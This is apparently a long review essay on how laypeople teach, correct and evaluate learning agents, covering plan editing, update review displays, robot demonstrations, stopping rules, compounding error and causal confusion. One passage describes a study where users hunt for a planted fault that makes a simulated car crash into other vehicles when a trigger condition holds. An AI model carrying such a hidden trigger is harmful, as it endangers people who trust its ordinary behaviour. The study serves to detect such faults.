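Most people are more likely to correct an agent that books flights than one that moves a robot arm. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) studied 248 people using a language-model agent for six tasks, including paying a credit card, arranging a television repair and planning a trip to Japan. The agent wrote a plan, then carried it out step by step in a simulation. The study's four groups differed in whether people could edit the plan and whether they could intervene while the agent carried it out.

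People who could edit the plan could add, delete, rewrite or split its steps. People who could intervene saw each action before the agent took it and could approve it, comment on it, or choose a different one. These corrections applied only to the current task, and the study doesn't test whether correcting one flight booking improves the next.

Involving people helped when the agent made a flawed plan or chose a wrong action, because they could fix the mistake. But it also increased their mental workload and made them less confident in their decisions. Editing can't improve a plan that is already perfect, and in some tasks people's edits made the plan worse.

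The agent's rules also made some sensible edits harmful. It turned each main step into exactly one action, so a step such as "look up the debt and repay it", which makes sense to a person, could lose half its content. The researchers explained this rule in a tutorial, but a user at home may never learn of it. The agent used GPT-3.5, an old model by current standards, so newer agents may not fail in this way at the same rate.

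People can also struggle to give useful feedback when no unusual rules are involved. *Feedback by Design* (2026) reports interviews with 16 users of conversational agents and identifies barriers that discourage people from giving high-quality feedback. The barriers were drawn from the 11 interviewees who had used agents for complex tasks, all from technology companies or academic institutions. Laypeople may well face the same barriers and others, but these interviews can't show how often their corrections fail.

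He and colleagues also tested whether people who took part in the work knew when to trust it. They asked each person whether the plan could produce a correct outcome. An answer counted as calibrated if the person said yes to a plan that experts rated 5 out of 5, or no to any other plan. They applied a similar rule to the results of carrying out the plan. Taking part did not improve calibration. The researchers suggest that plausible plans misled people into trusting the agent when it was wrong.

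This measure mixes people's judgement with the quality of the plans. Suppose 100 people each see one plan and all of them trust it. If 50 of the plans are perfect, 50 people count as calibrated. If editing then raises the number of perfect plans to 70 or lowers it to 40, the number of calibrated people changes to match, although nobody's judgement has changed. The measure can also be too strict, because someone who knows they can intervene later may reasonably trust a plan with a missing detail, yet that answer is scored as a mistake.

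Asking everyone to judge the same good and bad plans after the task would separate people's judgement from the quality of their plans.

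## Can teachers tell whether the agent has improved?

An extra lesson can make an agent worse. This happened to the robot arms that scooped almonds after novices tried to correct them, and to some of the arms that people retaught to carry a cup past a laptop. Teachers can undo the lesson if they notice the decline, but otherwise they will build on it. Whether they notice depends heavily on which test runs they see.

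### Five rounds of corrections

Solomon and colleagues tested this with their game, in which an agent collects coloured balls on a grid. The agent gained 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one. It lost 2 for a red ball, 3 for stepping into lava and 0.1 for every step. The researchers recruited 308 people online and analysed 280, after removing those who gave no relevant corrections or failed an attention check.

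Participants learned the scoring rules, took a short quiz and played three practice games themselves. They then went through five rounds of teaching:

1. The participant watched the agent play on one board.
2. Wherever they disagreed with a move, they entered the move they would have made.
3. The computer picked a new policy that agreed with as many of their corrections so far as possible.
4. The participant saw the old and new policies side by side.
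5. They kept the new policy or went back to the old one.

The researchers warned participants that an update could make the agent better or worse. Four groups got different information about each update.

| Group | People | What they saw after an update |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 69 | A notice that the agent had changed, with no chance to refuse |
| Same board | 62 | Both policies on the board they had just corrected |
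| Random board | 76 | Both policies on a board drawn at random from a set of 18 |
| Most-different board | 73 | Both policies on a board where their scores differed most |

In the control group, where every update took effect automatically, updates helped 74% of the time on the corrected board but only 65% of the time across the 18 boards. An update can therefore help on the board the teacher corrected and do harm on others. In the invented example below, the new policy favors green balls more than the old one did.

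| Board | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| The corrected board | Blue ball in 20 steps: 4 − 2 = 2 | Both balls in 24 steps: 6 − 2.4 = 3.6 |
| A board with lava beside the green ball | Blue ball in 20 steps: 4 − 2 = 2 | Both balls and one step into lava, in 24 steps: 6 − 3 − 2.4 = 0.6 |

A teacher who sees only the corrected board will rightly conclude that the agent improved on it. But keeping the update is still a mistake if most boards have lava beside the green ball.

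### When an update does harm

The same-board group was best at judging whether the agent had improved on the corrected board, although its lead over the control group was only marginally significant (p = 0.088). The most-different group was best at judging whether the agent had improved across the 18 boards (p = 0.003 against the same-board group, and p < 0.0001 against the other two).

The two displays had different strengths:

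| Right choices | Same board | Most-different board |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful updates, judged on the corrected board | 89.8% | 77.7% |
| Harmful updates, judged across 18 boards | 42.0% | 72.7% |

People who saw the same board kept 58% of the harmful updates. The most-different group kept fewer of them, and it also did slightly better than the same-board group on helpful updates when judged across the 18 boards. Its members were therefore better at telling the two apart, because rejecting more updates of every kind would also have made them lose more of the helpful ones.

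The published test statistics imply that the harmful-update figures come from 29 correct choices out of 69 and 56 out of 77. Both totals exceed the number of people in the group, so the researchers must have counted some people more than once and treated their choices as independent, which makes the p-values too small. But the 31-point gap is large enough that it would still be significant (p ≈ 0.006) even if the data amounted to only half as many independent choices.

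A random board was less useful even though the researchers drew it from the same 18 boards that defined overall performance. One likely reason is that a random test often shows no difference. If another lesson raised the number of situations the racing car can handle from 40 to 50 out of 100, without spoiling any of the original 40, a situation picked at random would reveal the improvement one time in ten. Five random situations would have a 41% chance of including at least one that reveals it.

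Looking for the biggest difference can also mislead teachers, because that difference may not be typical. If an update lowers the score by 9 points on one board and raises it by 1 point on each of the other 17, the average change is (17 − 9)/18, a gain of 0.44 points, but a teacher who looked only at the board with the biggest difference would see a loss.

Showing several differences reduces this risk. Suppose a lesson teaches the car to handle five new situations but makes it worse at 15 it handled before. A single clip drawn at random from these 20 situations would have a 25% chance of showing an improvement and misleading the teacher. If the teacher saw clips of five of the 20, there would be a 93% chance that most of them would show a decline.

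### Final scores, ratings and delegation

After five rounds, agents in the most-different group scored an average of 9.77 across the 18 boards, compared with 9.02 in the random-board group (p = 0.037) and 8.11 in the control group (p < 0.0001). The control group could not refuse updates, so its low score reflects a lack of choice as well as a lack of information. Solomon and colleagues write that the most-different group ended up with better agents than the same-board group, but they report no significance test for that comparison.

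People in the most-different group, whose agents scored highest, also gave their agents the highest ratings, averaging 3.64 on a scale where 4 meant "as good as me". The averages were 3.13 in the same-board group (p = 0.026) and 3.09 in the control group (p = 0.014).

The evidence on delegation is weaker. Going by the test statistics, about 47% of the most-different group let the agent play when a bonus depended on the next game, compared with about 35% of the control group, 34% of the same-board group and 30% of the random-board group. The difference from the random-board group was significant (p = 0.02), but the differences from the same-board group (p = 0.068) and the control group (p = 0.078) were marginal. These tests were one-sided, so they counted only differences in the predicted direction. Two-sided tests would roughly double each p-value.

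More delegation is an improvement only if the right people delegate. In the most-different group, people who let the agent play had better agents than those who played themselves (p = 0.006), and the researchers found no such difference in the other groups. This suggests that the most-different group was better calibrated, but the researchers did not test whether the groups differed from each other in this respect. Comparing the agents' scores with people's own scores in the practice games could help show who was right to delegate.

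Satisfaction ratings would have been a poor guide to which display to use. Average satisfaction did not differ significantly between the same board (4.98), the most-different board (4.90) and a random board (4.61). The same board scored significantly higher than the other two on one item, whether the display helped people see how their feedback had changed the agent (5.06, against 4.55 and 4.47). This is reasonable, since people's influence is easiest to see on the board they corrected. But a designer who relied on that item would choose the display with which people kept most of the harmful updates. Solomon and colleagues suggest combining displays so that teachers see both their own influence and its wider effects.

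### Finding a revealing test without the true score

The participants' corrections only selected among six policies that the researchers had trained in advance, and did not train the agent. The policies differed in how they responded to lava and to the three colours of ball. Using pre-trained policies kept the experiment manageable, but real updates may be subtler, or may break an agent in ways that none of the six policies would show.

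A bigger obstacle to using the method is that the computer used the true scoring rule, which participants also knew, to find the most-different board. A deployed system may have no such rule, because people often teach an agent when nobody has written down what they want. If a system could already score every run as its teacher would, it could reject most harmful updates without asking the teacher.

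Amitai and Amir (2021), in *I Don't Think So*, describe a way to find revealing differences between two agents without a true score. It uses each agent's own estimates of how much reward it can expect from a given situation:

1. One agent plays, and at every step the computer checks what the other would have done.
2. When they disagree, the computer lets each continue separately for a few steps (five in a game about a frog crossing a road, ten on a simulated motorway).
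3. It adds the two agents' estimates for the situation each one reaches, after putting the estimates on a common scale from 0 to 1. The difference between the two totals is the importance of the disagreement.
4. It repeats the process with the other agent in the lead, then makes clips of the most important disagreements.

If the first agent reaches a situation that the two agents value at 0.9 and 0.8, and the second reaches one that they value at 0.3 and 0.2, the importance is |1.7 − 0.5| = 1.2. If the agents overtake a lorry on different sides and end up in equally good positions, the importance is close to zero and the clip is left out.

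In a user study, people identified the better of two agents more often with these clips than with separate highlights of each agent. The participants had not taught the agents, so the study doesn't show how well the clips would work for people judging an agent they had taught.

The method also reproduces the agents' mistakes. If both the old and new versions of an agent wrongly rate lava as harmless, the method may treat a clip that ends in lava as unimportant. Agents that only copy demonstrations usually have no estimates of future reward for the method to use. For a car trained this way, a designer could instead look for places where the old and new versions steer most differently and let the teacher decide which is better.

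### A map of successes and failures

Sena and Howard examined whether seeing the right test runs makes people teach better. They measured efficacy (the share of required situations that the robot can handle) and efficiency (efficacy per demonstration).

In their first experiment, 30 people with no background in robotics or machine learning guided a small robot arm by hand through a maze. The robot had to learn to reach the goal from anywhere in a starting zone, which the researchers represented with 140 points. Each person taught the task under three conditions:

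- With no feedback, they never saw what the robot had learned.
- With a map, they saw the robot's predicted path from each starting point after every demonstration, in green if it would succeed and red if it would fail.
- With a map and rules, they also had instructions on where to demonstrate next, such as starting close to a successful path in the area with the most failures.

Median efficiency was 7.6% without feedback, 13.4% with the map and 14% with the map and rules. The map made a significant difference (p = 0.006), but adding the rules did not.

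The difference in efficacy was even clearer. With the map, everyone came close to covering the whole starting zone. Without feedback, only seven people covered it reasonably well, and people tended to give fewer demonstrations. People who can't see a robot's failures apparently tend to stop too soon.

Some of the improvement may come from practice, because Sena and Howard don't report varying the order of the three conditions. The map also gave teachers unusually complete information by showing the result for every point the researchers used for scoring. Such a map is possible only when a computer can work out all the paths quickly.

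### Five tests from a tray of a hundred

The second experiment used a task that was too slow to test completely. At a horticultural production site, 36 workers with no background in robotics or machine learning taught a robot arm to lift a plant out of a tray and drop it into a bin. The tray had 100 positions and each run took about 25 seconds, so testing every position would have taken about 42 minutes.

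The workers taught the task three times, starting over each time, with up to 15 minutes per session. Nine people taught under each of four conditions.

| What the teacher saw during the session | Average efficiency | Efficiency in the third session |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.8% | 11.4% |
| A replay of each demonstration | 13.9% | 11.9% |
| Tests on plants the teacher chose | 15.3% | 13.7% |
| Tests on the four corners and centre of the tray, after each demonstration | 23.5% | 27.0% |

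Overall, the spread-out tests led to significantly higher efficiency than every other condition (p < 0.001). In the first session, they were not significantly better than replays or self-chosen tests, so people may have needed some experience to use them well.

The paper describes these results as improvements of about 180% in the maze and 169% with the plants, but those figures are ratios, not gains. In the maze, 13.4 / 7.6 = 1.76, a gain of 76%. With the plants, 23.5 / 14.0 = 1.68, a gain of 68%, where 14.0 is the average of the other three conditions.

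Higher efficiency did not mean that the finished robots were better. Sena and Howard also counted the teaching failures in each group:

| Total for the group | No feedback | Replays | Self-chosen tests | Spread-out tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undemonstrated positions the robot couldn't handle | 499 | 619 | 485 | 827 |
| Redundant demonstrations | 54 | 51 | 39 | 6 |
| Demonstrations on the wrong plant | 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

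Each group had nine people who each taught three times, for a total of 2,700 positions. Teaching was most efficient with spread-out tests, but it also left the largest share of positions that the robots couldn't handle, about 31%, compared with about 18% in the groups with no feedback or self-chosen tests.

The likely reason is that testing left less time for demonstrations. Running five tests after every demonstration took about two minutes each time, in a 15-minute session. Dividing the share of positions the robot handled by the efficiency suggests that these teachers gave only about three demonstrations per session, while the others gave five or six. Sena and Howard acknowledge that the teachers who gave fewer demonstrations may have run out of time or stopped because they thought the robot had seen enough.

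Giving fewer demonstrations can also raise efficiency by itself. The very small number of redundant demonstrations suggests that the tests helped people choose what to show next, but a group that stops early also has fewer chances to repeat itself. Comparing the robots after an equal number of demonstrations would show how much the choices improved, and comparing them after equal time would show whether the benefit of the tests justified the time they took.

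Replays may also help teachers avoid demonstrating on the wrong plant. Nobody in the replay group made this mistake, perhaps because seeing it repeated immediately made it obvious. But there were only ten such mistakes in the whole experiment. If they were equally likely in every group, the chance of none occurring in the replay group would be about 6%.

The researchers did not ask teachers in either experiment how many starting points or plants they thought the robot could handle, so the teachers' beliefs are inferred from how they taught.

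### Who should choose the tests

Both papers suggest that having an agent repeat what it was taught is a poor way to judge what it can do in other situations. In both, the tests the researchers chose also had some advantage over the alternatives. But they chose those tests to inform different decisions, and a test that helps with one decision can be useless for the other.

A teacher deciding whether to undo an update needs to see what changed. The most-different board is good for this, but it can leave out a weakness that both versions share. For example, if the car failed on sharp right-hand bends both before and after the lesson, a search for differences will miss those bends.

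Tests spread across the task are more likely to reveal such a weakness, so they suit a teacher deciding what to demonstrate next or whether to stop. But they may miss a small improvement, because the old and new versions can easily get the same results on five tests. A teaching program could run both versions of the car on the same varied set of tracks and show clips of where they differed most. It could also report how many laps each completed, which it could count without knowing the teacher's finer preferences.

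Letting people choose their own tests may still be worthwhile if they have a particular suspicion to check. In *ASQ-IT*, Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025) built a system for finding clips of an agent's behavior. The user fills in menus to describe a situation, such as a car starting in lane 1 behind another vehicle and finishing in lane 4, and the system searches a library of recorded runs for clips that match.

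The researchers first tested whether laypeople could use the menus. Forty people had about ten minutes of training, then matched descriptions, menu settings and clips in six multiple-choice questions. On four of the six questions, about 90% chose the right answer from four options. Most mistakes came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or ignoring a condition that applied to the whole clip. The results show that laypeople can understand such requests, but the test didn't measure whether they would make useful ones.

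In a second study, 13 graduate students who had taken a course in AI or machine learning looked for a fault in a simulated car. The car drove normally until it was in lane 2 and directly above another car on the screen, then tried to crash into other vehicles. Eight students could request clips, while five watched clips that an algorithm had selected as important. Four of the eight and one of the five identified the exact trigger, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

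The students' methods differed more clearly than their results. Those who could request clips looked for evidence against their own theories. One student suspected the correct trigger for the fault, then checked whether the fault also appeared when the car was above another vehicle in a different lane. The students with preselected clips could not do this, and all five complained that they lacked control.

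The plant workers may have gained little from choosing their own tests because they had no comparable theory to check. Amitai and colleagues suggest that people could start with clips the system chooses and then request their own. That would suit a lay teacher who doesn't yet know what to look for, but nobody in these studies tried it.

### Letting the robot decide when to stop

Even with good tests, teachers have to decide when the agent has learned enough. In *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024) have the robot make that decision. They define demonstrations as sufficient when the robot can be highly confident that its policy is nearly as good as the best possible one, judged by what the teacher wants. The robot doesn't know exactly what the teacher wants, so it has to consider many possibilities.

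After each demonstration, the robot does the following:

1. It draws a large sample of scoring rules that could explain the demonstrations. Rules that make the teacher's actions look sensible appear more often.
2. It finds the best policy for the most probable rule and adopts that policy.
3. For every rule in the sample, it calculates how far its policy falls short of the best policy for that rule. This is called the regret.
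4. It sorts the regrets and checks a value near the top. If that value is below a chosen threshold, the robot stops asking for demonstrations.

The formula is

regret = (best score − robot's score) / (best score − random policy's score).

A regret of 0 means that no policy would do better, and a regret of 1 means that the robot might as well act at random. Suppose the racing car has narrowed its teacher's wishes down to three possibilities:

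| What the teacher may care about most | Best score | Robot's score | Random score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 100 | 90 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Smooth driving | 80 | 60 | 20 | 0.33 |
| Staying off the kerbs | 50 | 20 | −10 | 0.50 |

Suppose the threshold is 0.3 and the required confidence is 95%. If the three possibilities have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, there is a 40% chance that the regret is above 0.3, so the car asks for another demonstration. If further demonstrations change the probabilities to 96%, 3% and 1%, the car can stop asking.

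The robot can only estimate these probabilities from a sample of rules, so it adds a safety margin. With 100 sampled rules, it checks the 99th-lowest regret instead of the 95th. The bound is still far more practical than earlier mathematical guarantees. Trinh and colleagues calculate that one earlier guarantee would require 180,451 demonstrations for a threshold of 0.3 in a small grid world.

The robot can make two kinds of error. A false positive means that it stops although its true regret is above the threshold, leaving the teacher with a poor agent. A false negative means that it asks for more demonstrations although it is already good enough, which wastes the teacher's time. The researchers combined the two in a standard measure called the F1 score:

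F1 = correct stops / (correct stops + half of all errors).

With 90 correct stops, 5 false positives and 10 false negatives, the F1 score is 90 / 97.5 = 0.92. The score would be the same with 10 false positives and 5 false negatives, even though a false positive (stopping too soon) is usually the worse mistake. It therefore helps to see the two error rates separately.

In simulation, Trinh and colleagues compared their method with two simpler ones. A robot using the *convergence* rule stops when its policy has not changed for several demonstrations in a row. This rule had significantly lower F1 scores than their method, since a policy can stop changing just because the teacher keeps showing similar things. A robot using the *validation* rule sets some demonstrations aside and stops when its policy matches all of them. This rule's F1 scores were not significantly different from those of their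 method, but it needed more demonstrations.

The researchers also replaced some of the simulated demonstrations with poor ones. The false-positive rate stayed below 5% until about 20% of the demonstrations were poor.

They then recruited 11 people from a university campus to teach agents in a grid world and a simple driving game. Each demonstration was one action in one situation, such as turning left at a particular square. Everyone used all three stopping rules without knowing which was active, then rated from 1 to 5 how well the agent's policy matched what they wanted.

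| | New method | Convergence | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world: share of situations demonstrated | 22% | 45% | 64% |
| Grid world: average rating | 4.31 | 3.47 | 4.00 |
| Driving: share of situations demonstrated | 25% | 69% | 60% |
| Driving: average rating | 4.15 | 3.00 | 4.00 |

The new method needed significantly fewer demonstrations in both games. It also received the highest ratings, but the differences in ratings between the three rules were not significant in this small group. On average, 14% of people's demonstrations in the grid world and 8% in the driving game did not show the best available action. Those rates are within the range the method tolerated in simulation, though people's mistakes may be more systematic than simulated ones. The researchers don't report how often the robot stopped too soon with these human teachers.

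The same calculation could help a teacher judge an update. In another version, the robot estimates how much its policy improves on an existing one and stops when even a cautious estimate exceeds a target, such as 20%. If the existing policy were the one from before the latest lesson, the robot could warn the teacher when it had no good evidence of improvement. Trinh and colleagues tested this version only in simulation and only as a stopping rule, with F1 scores of 0.95 or higher.

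Both versions depend on strong assumptions. The robot must measure everything the teacher cares about, interpret the demonstrated actions correctly, and work out a good policy for any scoring rule. If the car's software has no way to represent kerbs, none of its candidate rules can take them into account. The software could then calculate a high probability that the car had learned enough, even though the car still drove over kerbs.

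The bound also applies only to the environment that the robot uses in its calculations. A car that calculates its regret on the training track may stop with a well-founded bound for that track but no bound for any other. To cover other tracks, it would need a model of them, and someone would have to choose which ones to include.

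## Why ratings and robustness come apart

A teacher may rate the car they trained 6 out of 7 even though it finishes only a third of its laps on unseen tracks. Perhaps the teacher watched too few runs, the car learned something that works on only one track, or the work of teaching influenced the teacher's opinion. The rating may even be accurate, and the robustness score too narrow or noisy to match it. More laps from the teacher could fix one of these problems but not the others, so researchers who find a gap need observations that distinguish between these causes.

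### Too few tests

In the racing-car study, Zhu and colleagues required at least four test runs before a teacher could stop. Suppose the car finishes all four. If its true failure rate is p, it finishes any one run with probability 1 − p, and four independent runs with probability (1 − p)⁴. The highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with four successes is the one that makes this probability 5%:

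1. (1 − p)⁴ = 0.05
2. 1 − p = 0.05^(1/4) = 0.473
3. p = 0.527

The teacher therefore can't rule out that the car fails 53% of the time. To rule out failure rates above 10% with the same confidence, they would need to see 29 successes in a row.

Four runs can also contain less information than this calculation assumes. The racing car's policy always takes the same action in the same situation, so a teacher who tests it four times from the same start will see nearly the same lap four times. That amounts to one success, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%.

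A teacher who stops testing after a lucky streak will be misled even more often. A car that finishes 60% of its laps has only a 13% chance of finishing the first four, but it has a 72% chance of finishing four in a row at some point if the teacher tests it for up to 20 independent laps. A teacher who sees that streak and forgets the earlier failures will submit the car with confidence.

The 53% bound applies only to runs like the ones the teacher watched. Four perfect laps on one track don't limit the failure rate on other tracks unless the teacher assumes the tracks are alike. If the four perfect laps had each been on a different track, drawn at random from all the tracks that matter, the bound would apply to the overall failure rate on all the tracks that matter.

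However, people see more than success or failure. Someone who watches the car take every bend smoothly and well clear of the grass has better evidence than the formula accounts for. Running only a few tests should also make some teachers rate too harshly and others too generously, so it can't by itself explain why a whole group overrates its agents. Stopping after a streak of successes can explain it, and so can testing the agent only in the situations where it learned. In the grid game with the coloured balls, people who saw each update only on the board they had just corrected kept most of the harmful updates.

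To check for this cause, researchers need a log of every test run. If this is the cause, teachers' ratings will correlate with the success rate in the runs they watched but not with the rate in the scored runs. Teachers who tried more varied starts should also make smaller errors.

### Small slips that grow

Two cars can drive equally well on the training track and very differently elsewhere, because only one can recover from a small mistake. Imitation learning trains a policy on the situations the teacher encountered. Once the car drives itself, its actions determine which situations come next. If it turns slightly late, it ends up closer to the grass than the teacher ever drove, where its next action is less reliable and may take it further off course. Researchers call this *compounding error*.

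*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains how bad it can get. Let T be the number of steps in the task, and ε the average chance per step that the policy picks a wrong action in situations the demonstrator entered.

- The chance that the agent slips at some point is at most T × ε.
- If it never finds its way back, a slip can spoil at most T steps.
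- The expected number of bad steps is therefore at most T × Tε = T²ε.

The invented figures below use ε = 0.0001, or one wrong action in 10,000. In the racing game, 1,000 steps last 40 seconds.

| Steps in the task | Expected slips | Bad steps if the car never recovers, at most | Bad steps if it always recovers within 25 steps, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 100 | 2.5 |
| 2,000 | 0.2 | 400 | 5 |
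| 4,000 | 0.4 | 1,600 | 10 |

When the task doubles in length, the worst case quadruples for a car that can't recover, but only doubles for one that can.

Ross and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a racing kart that can fall off a track floating in space. When the kart learned only from laps driven by a human expert, adding more laps did not make it fall less often, because the laps were nearly all alike and showed little about recovering. The researchers' remedy, DAgger, lets the learner drive, records what the expert would have done in the situations it reaches, and retrains on everything collected so far. After 15 rounds, the kart never fell off.

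In a second game, *Super Mario Bros.*, the demonstrator was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from a distance. The agent that copied it had no examples of jumping from right against an obstacle, and it often got stuck there.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the shortfall grows at most linearly, rather than quadratically, with the length of the task if the learner trains with the *logarithmic loss*. This loss heavily penalises a policy for giving a demonstrated action almost no probability. The proof assumes that the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation, and that the learner uses one rule throughout and can represent the demonstrator's rule. In their tests on a simulated walker and an Atari game, the normalised shortfall did not grow with task length.

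Those conditions suit the trained programs that served as demonstrators in these tests better than they suit laypeople. A lay teacher may take the same bend differently on every lap. Foster and colleagues show that when demonstrators vary like this, quadratic growth can be unavoidable unless mistakes are easy to recover from.

Steering poses another difficulty because it varies continuously. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can then grow exponentially with task length, even when the physical system is stable. An error that grows by 10% at each step is 2.6 times as large after 10 steps and 117 times as large after 50. Exponential growth is a worst case, and demonstrations that cover enough different situations avoid it. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) also studies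 remedies other than changing the learning procedure, including more exploratory demonstrations.

A jolt to the steering is a good test for compounding error. A car with this problem drives well until the jolt, then drifts further from the road instead of returning to it. Without jolts, it will fail more often late in a lap than early, and disproportionately often on long tracks. Its teacher may not see these failures if the test runs are short and start from easy positions. In the racing-car study, the new system's advantage was largest with noisy controls, which fits this explanation, though the variation in its advantage across conditions could be due to chance.

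### The right action for the wrong reason

A driving policy can also copy its teacher accurately while relying on the wrong cue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Two policies learn from the same recordings, but only one can see the dashboard. The light is on at almost every instant of braking, so that policy can predict braking from the light alone. The other policy has to learn to brake for pedestrians. When the policy that relies on the light drives by itself, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the car doesn't start braking.

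This is *causal confusion*, in which the learner mistakes something that accompanies an action for the reason behind it. The video-game agent that learned to run right instead of fetching the coin made a similar error, but about the goal of the task rather than the cue for an action.

de Haan and colleagues point to driving results from another research group that show the same pattern. Two policies with the same design learned to drive in a realistic video game, but one also received the car's recent path as an input.

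| | With recent path | Without recent path |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on recorded driving (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The policy with more information predicted the recorded driving better but drove worse. A likely explanation is that a car's recent path shows what the driver was just doing, and drivers usually keep doing it, so a policy can predict well by continuing the last action. When the policy itself is driving, it also continues its own mistakes. Ordinary overfitting would not produce this result, because the recordings in the prediction test were not used in training.

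The evidence is limited because the interventions and collisions varied widely, and because de Haan and colleagues planted the misleading cue themselves in most of their own tests, for instance by printing the previous action on the game screen. These tests show that causal confusion can happen, but not how often it affects agents taught by laypeople. It may have arisen without a planted cue in Zhu's pilot tests, where a racing car wobbled after learning to steer left because it was already turning left. The car's formula used only a few relevant features, which should make causal confusion less likely, but rate of turn was one of them.

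To find the right cues, de Haan and colleagues train one network that can act on any subset of its inputs. Ten inputs give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subsets. The researchers then either run the network with different subsets and favour the inputs used in high-scoring runs, or ask the expert what to do in situations where different subsets lead to different actions. A lay teacher could answer such questions without knowing anything about the policy.

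Some causes are missing from the learner's inputs. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats the road hazard as a hidden cause that both makes the driver brake and switches on the light. It criticises earlier practical methods for assuming that the learner can observe such causes.

Researchers can look for causal confusion by hiding or changing one input at a time. If the car drives better with an input hidden, it was probably relying on the wrong cue. Adding more laps of the same kind does little to help, because the misleading cue appears alongside the right action in those laps too.

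### Fixes that work only where the teacher looked

Teachers tend to correct the mistakes they see. If the car clips the kerb at the third bend, the teacher demonstrates that bend again, sees the car get round it, and thinks better of the car. But the new demonstration may also have changed how the car takes all the other bends.

The most detailed test of this idea used a text classifier, not an agent. In *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, Wu, Weld and Heer (2019) asked 25 people with some training in machine learning to improve a classifier that labelled film reviews as positive or negative. Each person's classifier was trained on 400 reviews and started with about 6,460 words and phrases as possible clues. Participants saw 56 promising clues one at a time, with examples of their use, and decided whether to keep or remove each one.

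To help participants decide, the screen showed how well the classifier would score with and without the clue on a *development set* of 100 other reviews. The classifier was retrained after each removal, so participants saw the effect of their choices immediately. They did not see its score on a separate test set of 2,500 reviews. Both scores below are F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

| Reviews used for scoring | Before | After 56 decisions |
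|---|---|---|
| The 100 that guided the participant | 0.767 | 0.807 |
| The 2,500 kept hidden | 0.774 | 0.763 |

Participants improved the score they could see, but on average they did not improve the classifier. One reason is that a score based on 100 reviews is noisy. Keeping or removing a single clue typically changed the score by 0.04 or 0.05, and someone who chooses clues based on such changes is partly responding to chance.

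It is less certain that participants made the classifier worse. Wu and colleagues report that the drop of 0.011 was not statistically significant (p = 0.23), but their published figures don't quite fit that result. A standard deviation of 0.019 across 25 people would give a 95% interval of about −0.019 to −0.003, which excludes zero. Either way, there is no sign that the classifier improved.

The researchers then simulated 97,200 series of such decisions with different data, algorithms and ways of choosing, and again found no reliable overall benefit. The changes tended to help when the classifier had only 500 reviews for training and development combined, and to hurt when it had 5,000. Human knowledge may help more when data are scarce, as they usually are when one person teaches an agent.

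The 25 participants were not laypeople, but 100 crowd workers who judged words with invented scores weighed the evidence in much the same way. Both groups gave a word's emotional tone about three times as much weight as the displayed score. This suggests that laypeople would make similar choices, but the crowd workers never changed a real classifier, so their judgments don't show how those choices would affect one.

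Daee, Peltola and colleagues (2017) reported a more encouraging result in *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction*. Their program learned to predict star ratings from 500 reviews of kitchen products. University students and researchers then used sliders to say how likely each of 70 keywords was to be relevant, some after seeing the program's own estimates. With their answers, the error on 4,649 new reviews fell from 1.835 to about 1.75, whether or not they had seen the estimates, so people can add useful knowledge.

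But those who saw the program's estimates shifted their answers towards them, which led the program to count some evidence twice. Suppose the program estimates a 70% chance that a word matters, and a user with nothing to add repeats the 70%. If the program treats that answer as independent evidence, it squares the odds of 7 to 3 to get 49 to 9, and its estimate rises to 84% even though the user added no information. Daee and colleagues corrected for this by dividing the program's estimate out of the user's answer, which reduced the error for all 22 people who had seen the estimates, to 1.705 on average.

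A teacher who watches the car before choosing a demonstration is in a similar position, because the next lesson depends on what the car has just done. Neither experiment shows that this harms agents. The closest evidence from agents again comes from the grid game, where updates helped more often on the corrected board than across all 18 boards.

Testing saved versions of the agent would help show whether local fixes explain the gap between ratings and robustness. If they do, each version will do better than the last in the situations the teacher corrected, while scores on a fixed set of unseen tracks stay level or fall. Zhu and colleagues found that their cars improved from version to version, but they checked this only on the taught track.

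### Teaching changes the judge

Correcting an agent may lead a person to rate it differently from someone who only watched the same runs. *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) tested this with 153 online participants and a simulated face detector, which drew boxes around faces in three rounds of 30 photographs and made 18 mistakes in total.

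Seventy-eight participants corrected the boxes and believed the detector learned from their corrections between rounds. The other 75 only said whether each result was right. But the researchers had prepared every result in advance. Depending on the condition, accuracy rose from 70% to 90%, stayed at 80%, or fell from 90% to 70%.

People who corrected the boxes thought the detector was less accurate and trusted it less (p < 0.01 for both), whether or not it had improved. The effect was modest, explaining about 5% of the variation in trust. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people remember an error better when they had to correct it.

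The two groups differed in both what they did and what they believed. A follow-up, *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), separated these two factors by adding people who corrected boxes without expecting the detector to learn, and people who only marked results but expected it to learn. The detector's accuracy stayed at 80% for everyone. Believing that the detector was learning made no significant difference.

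The follow-up supports the original finding less strongly than its abstract suggests. Among 107 participants, those who corrected boxes did not differ significantly from the others in trust, and the difference in estimated accuracy narrowly missed significance. They judged the detector's change over time more harshly, but this difference was barely significant. The test was also not fully independent, because the researchers reused the earlier data for two of the four conditions.

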